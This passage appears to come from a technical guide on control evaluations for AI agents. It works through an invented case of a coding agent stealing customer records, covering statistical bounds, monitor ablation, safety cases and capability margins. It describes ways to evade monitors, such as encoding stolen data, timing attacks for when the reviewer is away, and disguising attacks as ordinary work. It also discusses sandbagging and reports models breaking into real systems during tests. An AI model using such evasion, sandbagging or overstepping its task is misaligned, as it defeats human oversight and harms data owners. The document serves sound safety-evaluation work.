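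The company also has to report every round of testing, because reporting only a round with no successes would be badly misleading. Suppose the true success rate is 1 per cent and the repairs don't lower it. A round of 300 runs still has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing no successes, and the chance of at least one such round in ten is about 40 per cent.

### Deciding whether the agent succeeded

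Automatic grading of agents is less reliable than it looks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found flaws in agent benchmarks that could make performance estimates wrong by up to 100 per cent in relative terms (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). In one airline customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 per cent of the tasks, because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as correct.

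They say that in a valid test, only an agent with the ability being tested should be able to solve a task, and a positive grade should mean that the agent solved it. They also recommend clearing leftover data between tasks and keeping the correct answers out of the agent's reach. In one benchmark for writing GPU code, agents could read the correct answer from memory that the test had failed to clear.

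For the coding agent, evaluators could put a unique code in every fake record and check whether the agent obtained any of the codes. The grader needs the database's own access log, stored where the agent can't change it, as well as the agent's messages, because the agent could encode or compress a code so that a search of the messages would miss it.

Where an AI model does the grading, it needs a precise description of what counts. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their graders a written definition of the behaviour in each scenario, then revised the instructions until the graders rarely disagreed with the researchers. Evaluators can also correct the measured rate for the grader's mistakes. If the grader flags a share $p$ of runs, catches a share $q_1$ of real successes and correctly clears a share $q_0$ of the rest, the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025)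 estimates the true success rate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the grader catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other runs. If it flags 2.88 per cent of all runs, the true success rate is 1 per cent, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false positives dominate the error when the event is rare. A control evaluation has few flagged runs, so people can read them all.

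Missed successes are harder to fix, and they make the containment look too good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns in a commercial agent's conversations, and concludes that a flagged rate near zero is weak evidence of the true rate. If the coding agent's grader were that poor, no flags in 300 runs would give an upper bound of about 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Evaluators can test the grader on thefts they stage themselves. If it catches 29 out of 29, they can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 90 per cent of thefts like the staged ones.

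### False alarms and lost work

A safeguard that blocked every command would pass the test and make the agent useless. Evaluators should also measure how the containment affects honest work, using the same monitor settings as in the attack runs. Otherwise a company could measure safety with a strict monitor and usefulness with a lenient one.

In an invented final test, evaluators mix 300 attacks with 5,700 honest runs. The monitor raises an alarm in 114 of the honest runs, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.4 per cent. The agent fixes 82 per cent of the bugs without the containment and 76 per cent of the same bugs with it, when each fix also takes 14 minutes of an engineer's time. The company can then decide whether the agent is still worth having.

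False alarms also affect safety. A company that shut the agent down at every alarm would do so after about 50 honest runs on average, so in practice an engineer has to confirm each alarm first. An engineer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one, so the test should count an attack as caught only if the engineer confirms the alarm.

Even this test makes the engineer's job unrealistically easy. If the company catches 270 of the 300 attacks, the engineer sees 270 real alarms and 114 false ones. But if real attacks happen once in 10,000 runs, the engineer will see about 200 false alarms for each attack. The evaluators could make the test more realistic by adding false alarms from past work until they make up most of the queue.

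### An upper bound from no successes

Suppose the repaired containment stops all 300 attacks. The usual standard error, $\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})/n}$, is then zero, which would imply that the evaluators know the success rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using this formula for small tests and recommends methods that still work when no trials or all trials succeed.

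The exact bound comes from the same calculation as the 0.3 per cent limit on the attempt rate after 1,000 clean everyday runs. If each of $n$ independent attacks succeeds with probability $s$, the 95 per cent upper bound $s_u$ is the value of $s$ at which a clean result has a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-s_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 300$, $s_u$ is about 0.99 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed. The bound is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

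The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.99 per cent, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which could still be higher. The bound also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is more general but which the paper describes as very conservative. For 300 clean runs, that inequality would give an upper bound of 7.1 per cent.

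Tighter bounds quickly become expensive:

| Upper bound wanted | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared figures like these with eight published test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. The suites were big enough to give useful evidence about harms that happen in 1 per cent of cases, but far too small for harms that happen in 0.01 per cent.

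### When 300 runs are fewer than 300 trials

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each attack has the same overall chance of success. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the exact method to certify automated control policies, meets these conditions by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. The coding agent's evaluators could similarly draw 300 bug reports at random from the kinds of work the agent will do.

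They might instead run 30 bug reports ten times each. Runs on the same report tend to succeed or fail together, so these 300 runs provide less information than one run on each of 300 different reports. If runs on the same report always had the same outcome, the 300 runs would provide only as much information as 30.

Evaluators can allow for this by giving each report its own success rate. In the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends, these rates vary around an average $s$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes are within a report. The chance of no success in $m$ runs on one report is

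$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}, \qquad a = s\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}, \quad b = (1-s)\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Raising this to the power of 30 and setting it equal to 0.05 gives the following bounds for 300 clean runs:

| Correlation within a report ($\rho$) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% |

Evaluators can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean result, because every run had the same outcome. They have to estimate it from earlier rounds in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a high value.

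More runs on the same reports won't solve the problem. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent. Ten runs per report give a good idea of how the agent performs on those 30 reports, but the company needs to know how the agent will perform on future ones. Conditions shared across runs also limit what the result covers. For example, if one engineer reviews all 300 runs, the result may not apply to the colleague who takes over at weekends.

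The red team's search is another source of dependence. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, learning from each, has completed one trial of the search. A second trial requires a different team that knows nothing of the first team's work. The 300 runs therefore bound the success rate of the adversary the red team found, but they give little evidence about whether another red team would find a better one.

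To test the search itself, evaluators could hide a known weakness in a copy of the containment and see how often independent red teams find it. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a red team succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the system is dangerous and 10 per cent if it is acceptable. One failed search then divides the odds of danger by nine:

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

If the second figure were 85 per cent instead of 10, a failed search would reduce the odds by only a third. A red team's break-in rate is therefore not enough to judge how much evidence its failures provide. The hidden weakness also needs to be about as hard to find as a real one.

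### Risk over many opportunities

A bound of 0.99 per cent per attempt may sound reassuring, but an agent at work gets many opportunities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one bad outcome in $N$ independent opportunities as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the risk on opportunity $i$. If every $p_i$ is at the upper bound from $n$ clean runs, this becomes

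$$1-(1-s_u)^N = 1-0.05^{N/n}$$

With $n = 300$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the result is 99.995 per cent. The test therefore can't rule out an almost certain theft, even though none occurred in its 300 runs. This figure is the worst case consistent with the bound rather than a forecast. One of the Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Under that assumption, 300 runs without a theft leave a 77 per cent chance of at least one theft in 1,000 attempts.

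To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 opportunities, the rate per attempt has to be about 0.00001, or 0.001 per cent. The number of clean runs needed to show this is

$$n = N\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298{,}000$$

The company could run many copies of the agent in parallel, but engineers would also have to review the agent's requests in each run. At ten minutes a run, the reviews would take them about 50,000 hours.

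Jones and colleagues offer a way to estimate rare risks with fewer test prompts. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. It also relies mostly on probabilities that are quick to compute for a short answer, and evaluators have no equally quick way to compute the chance that a two-day theft will succeed.

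Searching for rare behaviour directly has a similar limitation. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of behaviour that a model rarely shows. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects examples by ordinary sampling and fine-tunes the model on them. A red team with no successful thefts can't use this baseline because it has no examples to fine-tune on.

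### When being caught ends the deployment

The calculation for 1,000 opportunities assumes that the agent can keep trying even after it is caught. If the company catches most attempts and shuts the agent down the first time it catches one, the agent is unlikely to get many tries.

The agent's chance of eventually succeeding is then $s/(s+d)$, where $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds unseen and $d$ is the chance that the company catches it first. The earlier calculation of risk over a deployment used the same formula. With $s$ at 0.0099 and $d$ at 0.9, the agent's chance of succeeding before capture is about 1.1 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the first attempt, because the agent has a 9 per cent chance of being free to make a second.

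The evaluators can bound this figure directly. Suppose 270 of the 300 attacks ended in capture and the other 30 failed unnoticed. The 30 unnoticed failures settled nothing, so the evaluators can leave them out. Each of the remaining 270 attacks could have ended in success with probability $s/(s+d)$, and none did. The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore

$$1-0.05^{1/270} \approx 1.1\%$$

To show that the total risk is below 1 per cent, the company needs 299 captures without a success. If it catches 90 per cent of attempts, this takes about 330 runs instead of 298,000.

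This also changes which adversary is most dangerous. One that succeeds on 3 per cent of attempts and is caught on 90 per cent has a 3.2 per cent chance of eventually getting the records. A more careful one that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts and is caught on 4 per cent has a 20 per cent chance. If the company cares about the risk over the whole deployment, the red team should choose the adversary with the highest $s/(s+d)$ rather than the highest $s$.

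The low figure depends on several assumptions. The invented cases below start from $s = 0.0099$ and $d = 0.9$ and break one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | How it fails | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| The first capture ends the deployment | The company restarts the agent after each of the first four captures | 5.3% |
| A capture stops every copy | The company has 200 copies and stops only the one it caught | 89% |
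| The company catches the agent before it reaches the records | In 5% of attempts, the alarm comes too late | 6.6% |
| Engineers are as alert as in the test | They catch only 20% of attempts | 4.7% |
| Every attempt has the same odds | The agent waits for days when the engineer is away, when $s$ is 15% and $d$ is 30% | 33% |

The case of 200 copies assumes that they act independently and learn nothing from one another.

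The last failure is easy to miss in an average. If the engineer is away in 5 per cent of runs, only about 15 of the 300 attacks will happen in those runs. If none of those 15 succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate while the engineer is away is 18 per cent, compared with 0.99 per cent for the whole test. The evaluators should run a separate batch of attacks with the engineer away, or the company should stop the agent whenever nobody is there to review its requests.

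## Judging what a pass or a failure shows

In the final test, the repaired containment stopped all 300 attacks. The result now goes to someone who took no part in the test, such as the manager who decides whether the coding agent goes live. The manager should start by asking why the attacks failed, because there are three possible reasons:

- A hard barrier made the theft impossible. For example, the agent's machines had no network route to the customer database.
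- Detection stopped the theft in time. The log monitor raised an alarm or the engineer refused a request, and someone shut the agent down.
- The agent wasn't able to steal the records, and would have failed even with no safeguards in place.

The company caught the agent in 270 of the 300 attacks, but that count alone doesn't show that detection prevented any harm. A barrier might have stopped every one of those attacks a few minutes later, or the agent might have been searching the wrong part of the network. The transcripts help because they show how far each attack got. If the agent never reached the database's login screen, the evaluators have learned nothing about whether the login would have stopped it.

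### Removing one measure at a time

Evaluators can separate the three explanations by rerunning the attacks with one measure switched off at a time, then with all of them off. The table shows four invented companies that all passed the full test. Each figure is the number of successful thefts in 100 runs.

| Safeguards running | Barrier does the work | Detection does the work | Either is enough | Agent is unable |
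|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier removed | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection removed | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 |

The last two companies get the same results until the bottom row. One has two safeguards, each of which can stop the agent on its own, and the other has safeguards that nobody has really tested. A company that removed measures only one at a time would see only zeros and couldn't tell which position it was in. The coding agent got the records in 40 of 50 attempts on the open practice network, so it's unlikely that its 300 failures were due to inability, provided the final test used equally capable agents and similar tasks.

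The red team needs time to plan a new attack for each reduced set of safeguards. If, in a test without the engineer, it reuses an attack designed to fool them, the agent will waste effort on disguises, and the engineer will seem to have contributed less than they did.

With six safeguards, removing one at a time takes eight sets of runs, including one with all the safeguards on and one with all of them off. Testing every combination takes 64. A sensible shortcut is to remove all the barriers together, then all the detection measures together, and test individual safeguards only within the group whose removal changes the result. Even then, two safeguards in the same group can each make up for the loss of the other, so neither seems to matter when evaluators remove it alone.

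A pass stops being valid soonest when it depends on the agent being unable to carry out an attack. A barrier works no matter how capable the agent is, unless the agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Detection tends to weaken gradually, as agents get better at making an attack look like ordinary work. But a company can lose the protection of the agent's inability suddenly, through a routine upgrade to a new model, without changing any safeguard or setting off any alarm.

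For example, early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 18 per cent of attempts to complete a hidden side task while a monitor could read its reasoning. By September, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at this kind of task.

### Where the result fits in a safety case

A safety case for the coding agent might claim that the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting the customer records in the next six months. Balesni and colleagues describe three core arguments that could support such a claim. "Scheming inability" means that the agent can't reason about its situation well enough to pursue a hidden goal. "Harm inability" means that it couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to prevent it. "Harm control" means that the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the agent tried to subvert them.

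A pass supports a harm control argument if a barrier or detection explains it. If the agent was unable to cause the harm, the pass supports a harm inability argument instead and gives no evidence that the company's safeguards work. An inability argument also needs evidence that the agent wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately holding back. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore separately discusses whether sandbagging could have distorted the assessment of the model's limits.

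For harm control, the coding agent's safety case needs four supporting claims:

1. The red team's adversary was at least as dangerous as the agent could be.
2. That adversary's success rate was below the limit.
3. The real deployment is no easier to beat than the test was.
4. The company will notice any change that invalidates the result, and will test again.

The 300 runs are direct evidence only for the second claim. Evidence for the first comes from elicitation and sandbagging checks, and evidence for the third and fourth comes from knowing how the company operates. Balesni and colleagues warn that numerical estimates of overall risk made with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. They also want the case to cover a system's whole life, including training and internal use, whereas the coding agent's test covers a single deployment.

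Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading models were close to being able to do the reasoning that scheming requires, but only in ways that dedicated overseers could easily follow. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Much of the rest of the section depends on this claim, because a clean record is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden its misbehaviour. The first limitation the section lists is that covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

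Anthropic is less confident about its safeguards in the worst case, which is the closest to what a control evaluation assumes. It calls catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and affects everything the model does. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

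In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more concrete evidence instead. A control evaluation can provide some of this evidence, since an outsider could check a claim such as "no thefts in 300 runs against these safeguards". It is much harder to check that no better red team would have succeeded.

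### What a reviewer should challenge

A reviewer of the coding agent's safety case could concentrate on these assumptions:

1. **The safeguards in the test are running in deployment.** Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The reviewer should ask for recent logs showing that each safeguard is active on every route the agent can use.
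2. **The evaluators tested the whole system.** Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. A strong monitor is little help if its alarms go to an inbox that nobody reads.
3. **The adversary was strong enough.** The reviewer should ask which elicitation methods the red team tried, whether the last one still improved the results, and how the team checked for sandbagging.
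4. **The test resembles real work.** *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated 19 studies, and none achieved high external validity, meaning that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same result outside the experiment. For the most dangerous properties, the paper suggests, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test that realistic. The reviewer should therefore look for differences that would make the real deployment easier to attack.
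5. **Someone acts on an alarm in time.** The estimate of total risk assumed that the first capture would end the deployment. The reviewer can ask who has the authority to shut the agent down at three in the morning, and when that person last practised doing it.
6. **The result still describes the system.** The reviewer should compare the version numbers, permissions and staffing in the test report with those in use today.

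The reviewer should also ask what any earlier outside reviewer could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal report, so readers can't know whether the underlying data would have changed the review's conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's reviewers had far more access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it.

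### How long a pass lasts

A pass that depends on inability needs an expiry date. One way to set it is to compare the length of the dangerous task with what the agent can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the dangerous task is $m$ times as long as the agent can manage, and horizons double every $D$ months, the margin lasts

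$$T = D \log_2 m$$

A fourfold margin is two doublings, so at the current pace it lasts 7.2 months. The answer is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Twofold margin | Fourfold margin | Tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 12 months |
| 1.8 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 6 months |

The first row uses the longer-run trend that METR reported in January 2026. If progress continued at the November pace, a company relying on that trend would test again nearly six months too late. The last row shows what would happen if the pace doubled again. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's findings that such a doubling has already happened at Anthropic, where capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in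 the previous twelve months.

This deadline applies to a company that keeps upgrading its agent. An agent with fixed weights doesn't become more capable when a competitor releases a better model, although better tools or scaffolding can still increase its capability. The company has to finish the next test before the margin runs out. If a test takes six weeks and fixing the safeguards takes another month, a company with a 7.2-month margin should begin testing within about 4.7 months.

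The margin also has to start from the right horizon. METR's best-known figure is the 50 per cent horizon, and an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours will still complete some tasks that take a person 16 hours. Suppose its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^k}$$

where $H$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the agent's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, $k$ is about 0.86. A task four times as long as $H$ then has a 23 per cent chance of success. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the task would have to be about 200 times as long as $H$.

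A company that would accept a 1 per cent success rate should therefore measure its margin from the 1 per cent horizon. With a fourfold margin from there, the chance of success would be about 0.3 per cent today, 1 per cent after seven months and 3 per cent after fourteen. These figures come from extrapolating the curve far beyond the tasks anyone has tested, so a company would be unwise to rely on them alone.

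The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the agent's true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, a fourfold margin would really be 1.7-fold and would last less than three months.

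Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A safety margin between 2 and 30 minutes could disappear with a single new model.

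These dates may also be too pessimistic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If stealing the records is as messy as that work, the company may have much more time than the formula gives. But the internal figures describe everyday use, without a red team trying to bring out the model's full capability, so they are a poor basis for an upper bound.

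A new model version normally voids the result immediately, but a report can set out exceptions in advance. Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 set conditions under which its analysis would also cover later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The coding agent's report could do the same, for example by covering a new model only if it scores no higher than the old one on the theft tasks with all safeguards off. This is useful for small updates, but the comparison needs tasks hard enough to reveal a difference.

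### When benchmarks run out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. It can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but not how far beyond that the ability extends. Under the formula from item response theory, with the steepness $a$ set to 1, an agent whose ability is 3 units above a task's difficulty succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and one 6 units above succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time. On 20 such tasks, the first agent would fail about one and the second would probably fail none. Their scores would be almost the same, even though the second agent might be able to do far more dangerous things.

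METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Suppose a theft would take a human expert 48 hours. The central estimate gives the company a fourfold margin, but if the true horizon is 66 hours there is no margin, because the agent already has a better than even chance of success. Anyone who needs an upper bound on the agent's capability therefore has to use the top of the interval.

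Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but making them takes a lot of expert time. If two experts attempt each of 50 new tasks, and each attempt takes 32 hours, the work will take 3,200 hours. By then developers may have released models that can solve most of the tasks. METR did build harder tasks, and in November it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

As benchmarks saturate, evaluators rely more on judgement. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1's research abilities before deployment, it ran a few tests of its own but worked mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Judgements can differ even when evaluators have a lot of information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's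 July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Saturation is less of a problem for an argument from harm control. If the coding agent succeeds in every run with the safeguards off and in none with them on, the comparison is still informative, however capable the agent is. But the evaluators need to know that their adversary is as capable as the agents it represents, and a saturated benchmark can't confirm that.

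### What a failure shows

Suppose instead that the agent had reached the records in 21 of the 300 runs, as it did before the repairs. That would show that an agent with those tools and that motive can get past the containment. One genuine theft would be enough to prove this, but no number of clean runs can rule it out. Unlike a pass, a failure also stays valid until someone closes the gap.

The 21 thefts don't show that the agent wants to steal. The red team supplied the intention. If an obedient agent and a secretly hostile one would each succeed in 7 per cent of runs when told to attack, seeing a theft leaves the odds of hostility exactly where they were:

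$$\frac{P(\text{theft} \mid \text{hostile, told to attack})}{P(\text{theft} \mid \text{obedient, told to attack})} = \frac{0.07}{0.07} = 1$$

Anything the agent did beyond its instructions may be real evidence about its propensities. Suppose it got the records as instructed, then created a hidden account that it didn't need for the task. The evaluators should investigate that account separately.

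Anthropic made this kind of separate assessment after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The break-ins alone showed only that containment had failed. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models had kept to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

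A failure also doesn't always mean the company has to give up the agent. The company should first check whether the weakness exists in the real deployment or came from a mistake in the test. If it is real, the runs with individual safeguards removed may show which one to strengthen. If the agent got through only by following a plan people wrote, the company may have time to fix the problem before its agent can come up with such a plan itself.

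### What the rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* comes closest to requiring every part of a control evaluation. Developers who sign this voluntary code must assess four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control. They commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, including efforts to avoid being misled by sandbagging, and to testing how well their mitigations work and whether those mitigations can be circumvented. The wording on propensities is weaker. Evaluations must cover a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so a developer could argue that a particular evaluation needn't measure propensities.

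Even a developer who did all of this could do it in separate tests, because the Code doesn't require a single test in which an agent with its full capability and the worst propensities attacks the safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires capability tests to use strong elicitation, with the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Once a model reaches the "High" level, the framework also requires evidence that safeguards are sufficient. For safeguards against a misaligned model, OpenAI can argue from the model's lack of ability, its alignment or the oversight around it, so a propensity test is one option among several.

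The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its misalignment thresholds by what a model could do to undermine human control, not by how inclined it is to do so. It uses safety cases to judge whether mitigations are adequate. Neither company's framework, in those versions, requires all three elements in one test.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead requires regular Risk Reports. The August 2026 report covers capabilities, misalignment and mitigations, and includes evaluations of the automated monitoring that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic presents these as separate claims that together support a judgement about risk, rather than as the result of a single test.

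American state laws mostly concern what developers must disclose. A January 2026 guide from METR summarises California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 alongside the European Code. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, but lets them choose the tests.

A company buying a coding agent therefore can't assume that a developer who follows these rules has run a control evaluation. It should ask for the test date and the results with and without each safeguard. Under the European Code, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so a pass that relies on a threefold margin of inability could be out of date before the next report is due.
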